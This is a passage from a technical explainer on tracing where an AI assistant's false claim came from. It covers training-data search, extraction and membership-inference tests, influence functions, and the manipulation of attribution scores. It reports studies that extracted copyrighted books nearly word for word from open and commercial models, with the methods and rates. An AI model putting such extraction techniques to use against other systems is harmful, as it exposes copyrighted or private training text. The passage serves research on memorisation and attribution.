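Min and colleagues examined what the check misses on questions that OLMo-2-7B had answered wrongly, using GPT-5.2 to mark the hallucinated sentences. The check flagged 95 of 183 such sentences on HotpotQA and 95 of 202 on a similar set of questions, about half in each case. In 68% and 59% of the missed cases, respectively, the two names occurred together but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. The false claim about the bridge could easily be missed for the same reason. If construction began in 1931, many passages would contain both the bridge's name and that year, so the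 check would not flag the false opening date.

Adding a search for the exact phrase (subject, relation and object) raised detection to 81% and 77% and increased the number of retrievals by 39–51%. Many of the extra warnings may concern true sentences, because ordinary phrases are often missing from training data. The check for names alone can also raise false alarms, for example if the answer has "NYC" and the training data has "New York City".

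A false alarm in QuCo-RAG only causes an unnecessary search, but in an investigation it could lead someone to classify a claim as unsupported generation when the claim had a source. An investigator should therefore try other names and spellings, then read the passages that contain both names to see what relation they describe.

Anyone can run these searches on the OLMo 2 pretraining data through a public service. Building the index for about 4 trillion tokens took roughly 100 hours on 128 processors, and the index takes up 28 terabytes of disk space. A compressed version would take up about 4 terabytes.

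Min and colleagues also used the OLMo 2 data as a substitute for training data that other developers keep private. With GPT-5-chat, their system's rate of exactly correct answers was 5.5 and 8.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's on the two sets of questions. They attribute this to the large overlap between web-scale training sets. Searching such a substitute can show that a closed model's false claim was already on the web, but not that the developer trained on the page that contains it.

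## Testing for memorised text without access to the training data

Most developers keep their training data private, so an outside investigator can't search it for the bridge's wrong opening year, but can still test the model. Extraction checks whether the model can reproduce a suspected source text, and membership inference checks whether it predicts that text unusually well. The investigator has to run both tests with retrieval switched off, because otherwise the assistant could copy the text from a web page instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

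### Completing a passage from its opening

The standard extraction test uses 100 tokens of a suspected training text. The investigator gives the model the first 50 tokens (the *prefix*) and compares its continuation with the remaining 50 (the *suffix*, about 38 words).

*Exact extraction* succeeds if the model writes the suffix word for word when the software always picks the most probable token. *Near-exact extraction* allows a few differences, such as up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. *Probabilistic extraction*, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measures how likely the model is to write the suffix when the software picks tokens at random, as it normally does. As in ContextCite, it is the product of the token probabilities:

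p = P(token 51) × P(token 52) × … × P(token 100)

Even if the model gave every token in the suffix a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.5%, so a high value is unusual for text the model has not memorised.

The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B differed slightly from the book, so exact extraction failed. But the book's exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, which gives a 79% chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts. Including two slightly different versions raises the probability to 35.8%, and the chance of seeing at least one of the three in ten attempts to 99%. A continuation with a probability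 of 1% would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing, and one with a probability of 0.1% would need about 3,000.

Deployed assistants are harder to test. An outsider usually can't see their token probabilities and has to estimate p by counting successes over many attempts. The assistants also tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, so the standard test can miss text they have memorised.

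### Books recited by open and deployed models

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced licences, code and other widely copied text even without a prompt. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They couldn't see its training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a collection of text OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

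Later studies tested whole books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time, and counted the window's suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it from the text before it in the window.

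Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, even though it reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. Suffixes with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the Harry Potter book but 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular text a model has memorised. For a newspaper article about a local bridge, the amount is probably closer to that for *Sandman Slim* than to that for Harry Potter, unless many sites have copied the article.

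In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-exact passage |
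|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result doesn't show whether it had memorised the rest. This book was also unusually easy to extract, since most of the experiments on books still in copyright extracted 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' knowledge cutoffs, and none of the models could complete even its opening. The models have since been superseded, but the results show that a commercial assistant can store long texts almost word for word.

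### Recitation in ordinary use

A false claim usually comes up in ordinary conversation, not when someone is trying to extract a book. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) therefore measured *memorisation propensity*, how much training text a model reproduces without being pushed. The study used three open models with searchable training data and checked every output with a reimplementation of OLMoTrace. Each setting had 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and training collection.

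| What the model received | Outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The researchers compare ordinary use with deliberate extraction in a single score:

propensity = ordinary rate / (ordinary rate + rate with training prefixes)

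A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For long matches, ordinary sentences scored 0.035–0.220. With no prompt, Olmo 3 32B scored 0.821, but most of its long matches that the researchers inspected were coding exercises and other code. The training text that the three models reproduced without a prompt was mostly licences, code, templates and formulaic notices.

If assistants behave similarly, a short answer about a bridge is unlikely to be a long recitation. But these were base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could change the rates in either direction. Their prompts also weren't a sample of real questions, so a user who names an article or its author might get more of its text than these figures suggest.

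The models reproduced the true next 50 tokens of the document they had been given in only 1.0–2.2% of attempts, and most of the long matches came from other documents. An investigator who compared the output only with the suspected article could therefore miss text recited from another document.

The memorised passages were also unevenly distributed. Over ten attempts, 21.1–35.9% of the training prefixes produced at least one long match. Given the single-attempt rates of 9.0–13.6%, 61–77% would have done so if every prefix had been equally likely to produce a match. Some prefixes must therefore produce matches often and many others almost never, so an investigator can't use an average rate as p for the bridge article.

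### Comparing with text the model has not seen

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its cutoff.

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, while the rate expected for unseen passages was 1.84%. Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to have been in the training data. A long match is much stronger evidence than a short one, although the longer test detects fewer memorised passages.

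The researchers turned this comparison into a test for a single passage. The investigator computes the same extraction score, such as p, for the suspected passage and for N comparable passages that the model has not seen, called *controls*. The result is:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the suspected passage scores higher than all 99 controls, the p-value is 1/100. An unseen passage would score this high at most 1% of the time if it came from the same kind of source as the controls.

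The comparison also shows why failing to extract a text doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers used a recent book by the same author as the control. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of the older book a higher probability than anything in the control, which is evidence that it had memorised them. But only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts with 95% certainty. The control set the threshold at a probability of 10⁻²¹, and a passage at that level would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with the same certainty. An outsider who could only sample answers would miss most of what the model had memorised.

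### Membership inference

Membership inference doesn't need the model to reproduce a text. It measures how well the model predicts the text and infers from this whether the text was in the training data. The simplest score is the *loss*:

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]

A low loss means the model predicted the text well, but this may be because the text is simple or repetitive. The *zlib score* adjusts for this by comparing the loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression. A more powerful method, the *likelihood ratio attack*, trains many *reference models*, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the tested model resembles. This usually takes far too much computing power for a model the size of a commercial assistant.

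Early tests of these methods reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of the benchmarks shared WikiMIA's flaw. The seen texts were older than the unseen ones, so their dates and topics distinguished them. Das and colleagues' word-only classifier beat the published attacks on WikiMIA. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after a model's release and found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in all of them.

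Even after a random split, uneven deduplication can make the training and unseen sets differ. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in MIMIR, a benchmark whose creators removed unseen texts that overlapped with the training data. If a rare document has two copies and both are in the training set, deduplicating that set leaves one. If both are in the unseen set, both remain, because the creators compared that set only with the training data. The two sets then contain different proportions of duplicates, and a classifier can use such differences to tell them apart. On some versions of MIMIR, a classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.86.

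Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing Pythia models partway through training, comparing text a model had already seen with text that came later in the same shuffled sequence. Six attacks on five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs of 0.49–0.51, no better than chance.

AUC averages over every possible threshold, but an investigator making an accusation mainly needs few false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts, the attacks correctly identified 0.6–2.5% of the seen ones, compared with 1% for random guessing. The 2.5% came from the smallest model, and the best attack on the largest model identified only 1.6%. A positive result from that attack would raise an investigator's estimate of the chance that the model had trained on the bridge article from 50% to only about 62%.

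Results are somewhat better for newer and larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It matched the texts seen and unseen in training for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The simple zlib score and one method trained on labelled examples tied for the best average AUC, 0.68.

The more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on a well-known set of school maths problems, but only 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. Membership inference might therefore detect training on a standard maths test, but it is much less useful for an article about a bridge. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups, some AUCs rose and others fell, by up to 0.42, so a badly chosen comparison can hide a real signal or create a false one.

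Reference models are of limited help. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters. The likelihood ratio attack stayed below an AUC of 0.7 when models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs. In one experiment, training twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A falsehood repeated many times in the training data may be easier to detect for the same reason. The researchers found no correlation between success at membership inference and at extraction, so a negative result from one test doesn't predict the result of the other.

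*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a test's false-positive rate in a real case is normally unknown. Measuring it requires a sample of texts that could equally well have been in the training data but weren't, which people outside the developer can't normally obtain. The objection also applies to the controls in an extraction test, but it matters less when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, because models almost never do this with text they haven't been exposed to.

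### Testing the bridge article

Suppose an investigator suspects that the model learned the wrong date from a 1930 newspaper article announcing that the bridge would open in 1931. The weakest test is to ask for the year and check whether the answer is 1931. If the model is guessing among ten equally plausible years, it has a 10% chance of giving 1931 in each attempt and a 65% chance of giving it at least once in ten attempts.

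A better test is to give the model the article's opening and measure the probability it assigns to the article's next 50 tokens, including the date. The investigator also runs several controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Articles on other bridges from the same newspaper and years, from paper archives that were not online before the model's cutoff | The model can predict this kind of article without having seen it |
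| The same article with 1931 replaced by other plausible years | The model knows the wording but is guessing the year |
| Questions about other bridges, each paired with a wrong year chosen at random | The model often produces a given wrong year by luck |
| The same opening without its publication date or phrases such as "next year" | The model works out the year from the prompt |

Finding the archive articles may take the most work, since the investigator needs at least 99 to reach a false-positive rate of 1%. Some may quote a press release that was already online. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had this problem with a new *Hunger Games* novel, which quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Leaving such passages among the controls makes the test stricter, so it can hide memorisation but will not create a false alarm. Testing many suspect articles can create false alarms. If the investigator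 tests 200 articles that the model never saw, about two will pass at the 1% level by chance.

If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from the article, including the false date, that is strong evidence that it trained on the text, though it may have trained on another copy. In the 2025 study of open models, Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from one such book. The passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

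Reciting the article under test also doesn't show that the model used the article in its original answer. If a retrieved page gave the same date, the model could have taken the date from that page. This is the attribution blind spot that Yu and colleagues described.

An extraction test can't show where the false date came from if the assistant stated it in its own words. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it described a scene with the book's characters and events in different words. The extraction score was 0%, even though the description showed that the model had learned the story, whether from the novel, a summary or a fan site. The assistant could likewise have learned the date 1931 from the newspaper article or from a history site that reworded it. An extraction test on the article could fail in either case, and it would also fail if the assistant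 had made up the date.

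## Estimating the influence of training examples

A search can find an article that gives 1931 as the bridge's opening year, and an extraction test can suggest that the model trained on it. Neither measures whether the article made the model more likely to answer 1931. Retraining the model without the article would measure this but is impractical, so researchers compute influence scores instead. The standard method, *influence functions*, uses the finished model's weights and the training text to estimate the result of retraining.

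### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over N training examples. To find out what one example z contributed, suppose the developer had given it slightly less weight in that average, by an amount ε. Training would then have minimised:

average loss(θ) − ε × loss(z, θ)

If ε is 1/N, the example drops out completely. The effect on the model's answer follows in four steps:

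1. The *gradient* of a loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how the loss changes as each weight increases. At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. If the weights then move by a small amount Δ, that gradient becomes approximately HΔ. H is the *Hessian*, a table of how quickly each slope changes as the weights move, or the curvature of the loss.
3. At the new minimum, the total gradient must be zero again, so HΔ = εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the example z. Solving for the movement gives Δ = εH⁻¹g.
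4. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the query, which here is the false answer. When the weights move by Δ, the query loss changes by about q · Δ.

Setting ε to 1/N gives the influence function:

change in query loss ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

In the bridge case, the query loss is −log P("1931" | question). A positive score means the loss would be higher without the document, so the document made 1931 more likely. A document that correctly gives 1934 might have a negative score. The gradients q and g show which weights the answer and the document each depend on, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how easily those weights move.

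Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017, according to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022).

A model with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 2) and the Hessian has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two documents, a newspaper article and a history site, are suspected of contributing to the false claim.

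| | Newspaper article | History site |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Score without curvature | 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 | 1×0 + 2×3 = 6 |
| Score with curvature | (1×2)/1 + (2×0)/4 = 2 | (1×0)/1 + (2×3)/4 = 1.5 |

The newspaper article is more influential once curvature is included, although the history site seems three times as influential without it. The loss is four times as steeply curved along the second weight, so the rest of the training data strongly constrains that weight. Removing the history site would therefore move it only a quarter as far as the score without curvature implies.

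These scores must still be divided by N to predict the effect of removing a document. With 1,000 training documents, removing the article would raise the query loss by 0.002, and the probability of "1931" would fall by about 0.2% of its value. With billions of documents, the predicted effect of removing one is usually tiny, so investigators mostly use the scores to rank documents.

### Approximating the curvature

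A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this problem and describes a fourth.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Extra passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it, as in the second row of the worked example | None |
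| TrackStar | Compresses the gradients, then estimates curvature from how their entries vary together | One |
| K-FAC | Treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices | One |
| EK-FAC | Corrects the scale of the K-FAC approximation | Two |

K-FAC saves a lot of space. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 256 trillion entries. The two K-FAC matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients at the outputs, have 32 million entries in total.

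Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied EK-FAC to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the study found that influence scores mostly reflected surface features of the text, although larger models showed more abstract connections. The highest-scoring documents for a false date may therefore only resemble the answer.

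The calculation can also run in reverse, from the generated sentence to the training texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the generated sentence more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. The training texts whose losses differ most between the copies get the highest scores. This avoids computing a gradient for every training text.

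To test the rankings, the researchers trained the original model for one step on the top three texts and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. On Wikipedia text, the average change was 101% for their method, 91% for BM25 (the word-matching formula), 6% for TrackStar and 4% for random texts. TrackStar ran without one of its curvature corrections. The test also closely resembles the reverse method run forwards, which may have favored that method. The researchers' method again did best when they retrained models without the top texts, but they tried this on only four generated passages, all in a literary style.

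### Retraining without the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores in a setting where they had a good idea of which sentences had taught the model a fact. They used small GPT-2-type models and facts from a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The models were trained on too little text to know most of these facts, so the researchers kept only those whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, an open collection of texts, and 3,221 for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

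They then trained a second version of each model without the sentences that named both entities of a fact the first version had learned. They also removed sentences that named just one of the entities, unless that name had at least 30,000 mentions. They made this exception because removing every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole collection.

The removals lowered accuracy on the supported facts only from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. They sometimes helped, because the test was multiple choice and a model that had lost "Warsaw" as a competing answer could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. The researchers therefore tested the influence scores only on facts that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not, which left 52 facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

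For each fact, they mixed the relevant sentences with 5 million others and ranked them all by:

influence on the correct statement − influence on an incorrect one

The subtraction should cancel the influence of sentences that merely share the topic. An investigator could do the same with "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" to look for documents that favor the false year over the true one.

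At most 35% of the top ten sentences for the Common Corpus model named both entities, and at most 26% did for the Wikipedia model. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. A photo caption with the bridge's name could reach the top of a list for the same reason.

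These percentages are a strict measure of success. A sentence that names only Paris may have helped the model learn that Paris is in France. The filtered models had lost many such sentences too, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of sentences naming both Paris and France. The scores also did far better than chance, since a random draw from more than 5 million sentences would almost never find one about the right fact. The top ten documents are useful leads, but an investigator who named the first one as the source would often be wrong.

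The results were better for some kinds of grammar than for others. When the models had learned which quantifiers can follow "there are", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction. For reflexive words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%. K-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much these results vary between training runs.

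They also cite two earlier tests on facts. In 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that state a fact. Also in 2025, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents that supported a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. The scores could still be right in both tests, because a model may not have learned a fact from the text that states it most clearly.

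The scores have better support from experiments in which researchers remove a large group of highly ranked texts and retrain. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* for 15 grammatical rules and five models with about 67 million parameters. For each rule, they set aside sentences that directly showed it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text. Accuracy on the rule fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell more than when they removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Removing the sentences selected for a different rule lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method hadn't just found generally useful sentences.

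This shows that the scores can identify text that causally affects the model. But a model learns a grammatical rule from thousands of sentences and may learn a false date from only one, and the experiment gives little indication of how well the scores would find that sentence.

### A different question from retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is true of a neural network, because its loss has many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

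Bae and colleagues measured the consequences on five small image classifiers. They removed random training images one at a time, retrained from the original starting weights, and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.08 and 0.12, where 1 means they put the images in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The estimates were therefore almost useless for predicting the result of retraining.

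They traced most of the discrepancy to three causes:

- Retraining starts from scratch and can end at a different low point, but the formula describes a small movement from the existing weights.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, called *damping*, which keeps the estimated weights close to the existing ones.
- If the developer stopped training early, further training changes the model even if nobody removes anything.

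Damping can change which document ranks first. In the worked example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry gives the newspaper article a score of 2/2 = 1 and the history site 6/5 = 1.2, which reverses the ranking again. With damping of 0.25, the article stays ahead by 1.60 to 1.41. An investigator should check whether the ranking holds under several reasonable damping values.

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the effect of adjusting the finished model so that it predicts one training example less well while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. Influence scores matched this effect much better, with rank correlations of 0.52–0.99 on the same five networks.

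This reply defends the method for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled training examples, but weakens it as a test of causal origin. A high score for the newspaper article would mean that the finished model's tendency to answer 1931 is sensitive to that article, but it would not establish that a model trained without the article would have answered differently.

### Randomness between training runs

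Even retraining the model without the article can mislead, because two runs on the same data produce different models, as Izzo's comparison of Pythia models showed. If the retrained model doesn't output 1931, the article's removal may not be the cause.

*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores also change with the order of the training data. In one comparison, an example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later. The problem affected influence functions and two other common methods, TracIn and TRAK.

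*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing one example and retraining is "not broken, just noisy". It proposes comparing the range of models that training could produce with and without the example. This takes many runs. Suppose the query loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing the article raises it by 0.002, as in the worked example. The developer would need about 5,000 runs with the article and 5,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

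The average can also miss an effect. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed one data point in a small regression example, the average prediction changed only modestly, but predictions varied much more between runs. Similarly, a document might make a false date appear in some versions of a model while barely changing that date's average probability.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a firmer mathematical basis. An alternative called *unrolled differentiation* follows the effect of one example through every update of a particular training run. They prove that, with long enough training and under certain conditions, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a part that the influence function can't capture. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single low point. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached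 a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the uncaptured part was negligible.

An investigation of a false claim concerns the one model that made it, and the order of the documents in that model's training run may have mattered. If the developer kept the necessary records, methods that follow the actual run are better suited to the investigation than methods that estimate an average over possible runs.

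### Facts repeated in many documents

The formula calculates the influence of a group of documents by adding their separate scores. This works for small changes to the training data but becomes less accurate for larger ones. Bae and colleagues found that the error from assuming a linear effect rose sharply as they removed more examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training data.

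Repetition also complicates individual scores, as it did with the two retrieved pages that gave the same wrong date. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by training a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Because the names were new, it could have learned this only from the researchers' documents.

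The researchers wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents per fact and measured what share of them each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK, which compresses gradients as TrackStar does, found about 90%, and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions, TRAK found almost none of the fact documents. BM25 did well throughout, but the made-up names made the documents unusually easy for it to find.

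Part of the problem is that a model learns little more from a token it already predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, the gradients of the ordinary loss and of an alternative, −log(p/(1 − p)), are related by:

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of alternative loss

If the model has learned to give "1931" a probability of 0.99 in the newspaper article, the ordinary gradient for that token is only 1% of the alternative gradient. Less predictable words elsewhere in the article then dominate the article's score. The source therefore becomes harder to find with the ordinary gradient as the model learns the false date better.

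Yu and colleagues used the alternative loss and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, gradient similarity went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Across six methods, the two changes raised the share found by 35–72 percentage points on average.

The improvement also held up on a separate benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 30% if the ranking used the standard scores and by 46% if it used both changes. Most of that gain came from the new loss, and choosing only the top tokens made little difference. It is also hard to decide how many tokens to keep in a real investigation, where nobody knows the right documents in advance.

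These experiments used single-token answers and facts that the model learned in a short round of extra training. A false date learned during pretraining on trillions of tokens is probably harder to trace.

### Accuracy and cost in late 2026

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared influence scores with the effect of removing single texts from one training run. They further trained three existing models on 512 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. They then replayed the run 50 times with the same starting weights and data order, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the loss on 64 other passages. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects.

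| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Time for 64 queries on OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 6 minutes |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 2 minutes |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 57 minutes |
| AdamW-influence, partial gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 3 minutes |

The first three methods need only the finished model and the training text. On the 7-billion-parameter model, their rankings agreed only loosely with what actually happened. AdamW-influence, which some of the same researchers developed, did better because it follows the updates of the training run. It can be used only if the developer recorded the optimizer's internal state (the running averages that determine the size of each update) during training.

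The test was also easier than a real case. Keeping the starting weights and data order fixed removed the randomness between runs, and each passage made up 1/512 of the extra training data, a much larger share than any document has in pretraining.

The times in the table cover only those 512 passages. In a separate speed test, Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a 110-billion-parameter model. Four H200 graphics processors handled 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, they would take about 110 years to score 10 trillion tokens, and 4,000 processors would take about 40 days with perfect scaling. The actual time may be shorter because a longer run would spread its fixed overhead over more text. Even so, few developers would use that much computing power to trace one wrong date.

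In practice, an investigator would score only part of the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues used a random sample of 5 million sentences and added the ones they knew were relevant. An investigator of a real error doesn't know which sentences to add, and a random sample would almost certainly leave out a single newspaper article. A text search can produce a shortlist to score, but if it misses the source because of its wording, the source won't be scored.

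### Ranking supporting documents instead

A developer may settle for the simpler task of finding training documents that support the claim. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this in *DataDignity* with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, further on the articles and rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models short questions about the contents and tried to identify the source article from each answer.

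The researchers also made it harder to succeed by matching words. Some candidate documents were "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. They asked each question in five ways: plainly, in a role-play, with key words replaced, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly.

Their best method is a small neural network that compares features of the answer with features of each document. They trained it on answers whose source articles they knew, with anti-documents as examples of wrong matches, and tested it on articles they had held back. On average, it put a correct document in the top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven text-search methods. A second method, which needs no such training, compares the model's internal activity on each document with the answer and combines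 this with text search. It scored 42.3% on the same measure.

The 52.2% may overstate how often the method identified the exact text, because a rewritten version that preserved the facts also counted as correct. The eleven alternatives included word-overlap and meaning-based searches but not BM25, which has been hard to beat in other tests. Training the method also requires many answers with known sources. A developer could create them by planting invented articles, as the researchers did, but it is unclear how well a ranker trained on these would work on ordinary web pages.

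Li and colleagues say that influence methods address a separate, causal question. An anti-document could have influenced an answer, for example by making the model more familiar with the subject's name, but the test would count that document as wrong.

### Manipulated scores

People may have reasons to manipulate influence scores. A publisher gains from a higher score if a developer pays publishers according to their influence on a model, while the owner of a document suspected of causing a harmful false claim would prefer a lower one.

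*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) tested the first case on image classification and text generation. One attack used general knowledge of the kind of data the model handled and raised the attacker's payment by at least 200%. The other needed only the model's predictions and raised the payment by 185–643%. This second attack exploited the fact that many methods tend to give unusual examples high scores. A strange document about the bridge could therefore score highly even if no one had tampered with it.

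Other attacks have worked on simpler systems. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) altered the output of influence functions for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and left large models to future work. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, manipulated a related measure in image classifiers using only the models' outputs. None of these studies tried to mislead an investigation into a false claim by a large assistant, so the size of that risk is unknown. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that attribution research rarely considers deliberate manipulation of the scores.

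An investigator can also get a convenient result without altering any data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods failed to support it. In the worked example, a developer who wanted to blame the history site could leave out the curvature, or keep it and add enough damping. The best protection is to choose the method and its settings before computing any scores, and to report every method's results.

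## Showing that a claim had no source

If the retrieved pages don't give 1931 as the bridge's opening year, the extraction tests fail, and no training document with that date turns up, the investigator may conclude that the assistant invented the date. This conclusion rests on elimination, so it could be wrong if the searches missed a source.

### What elimination leaves open

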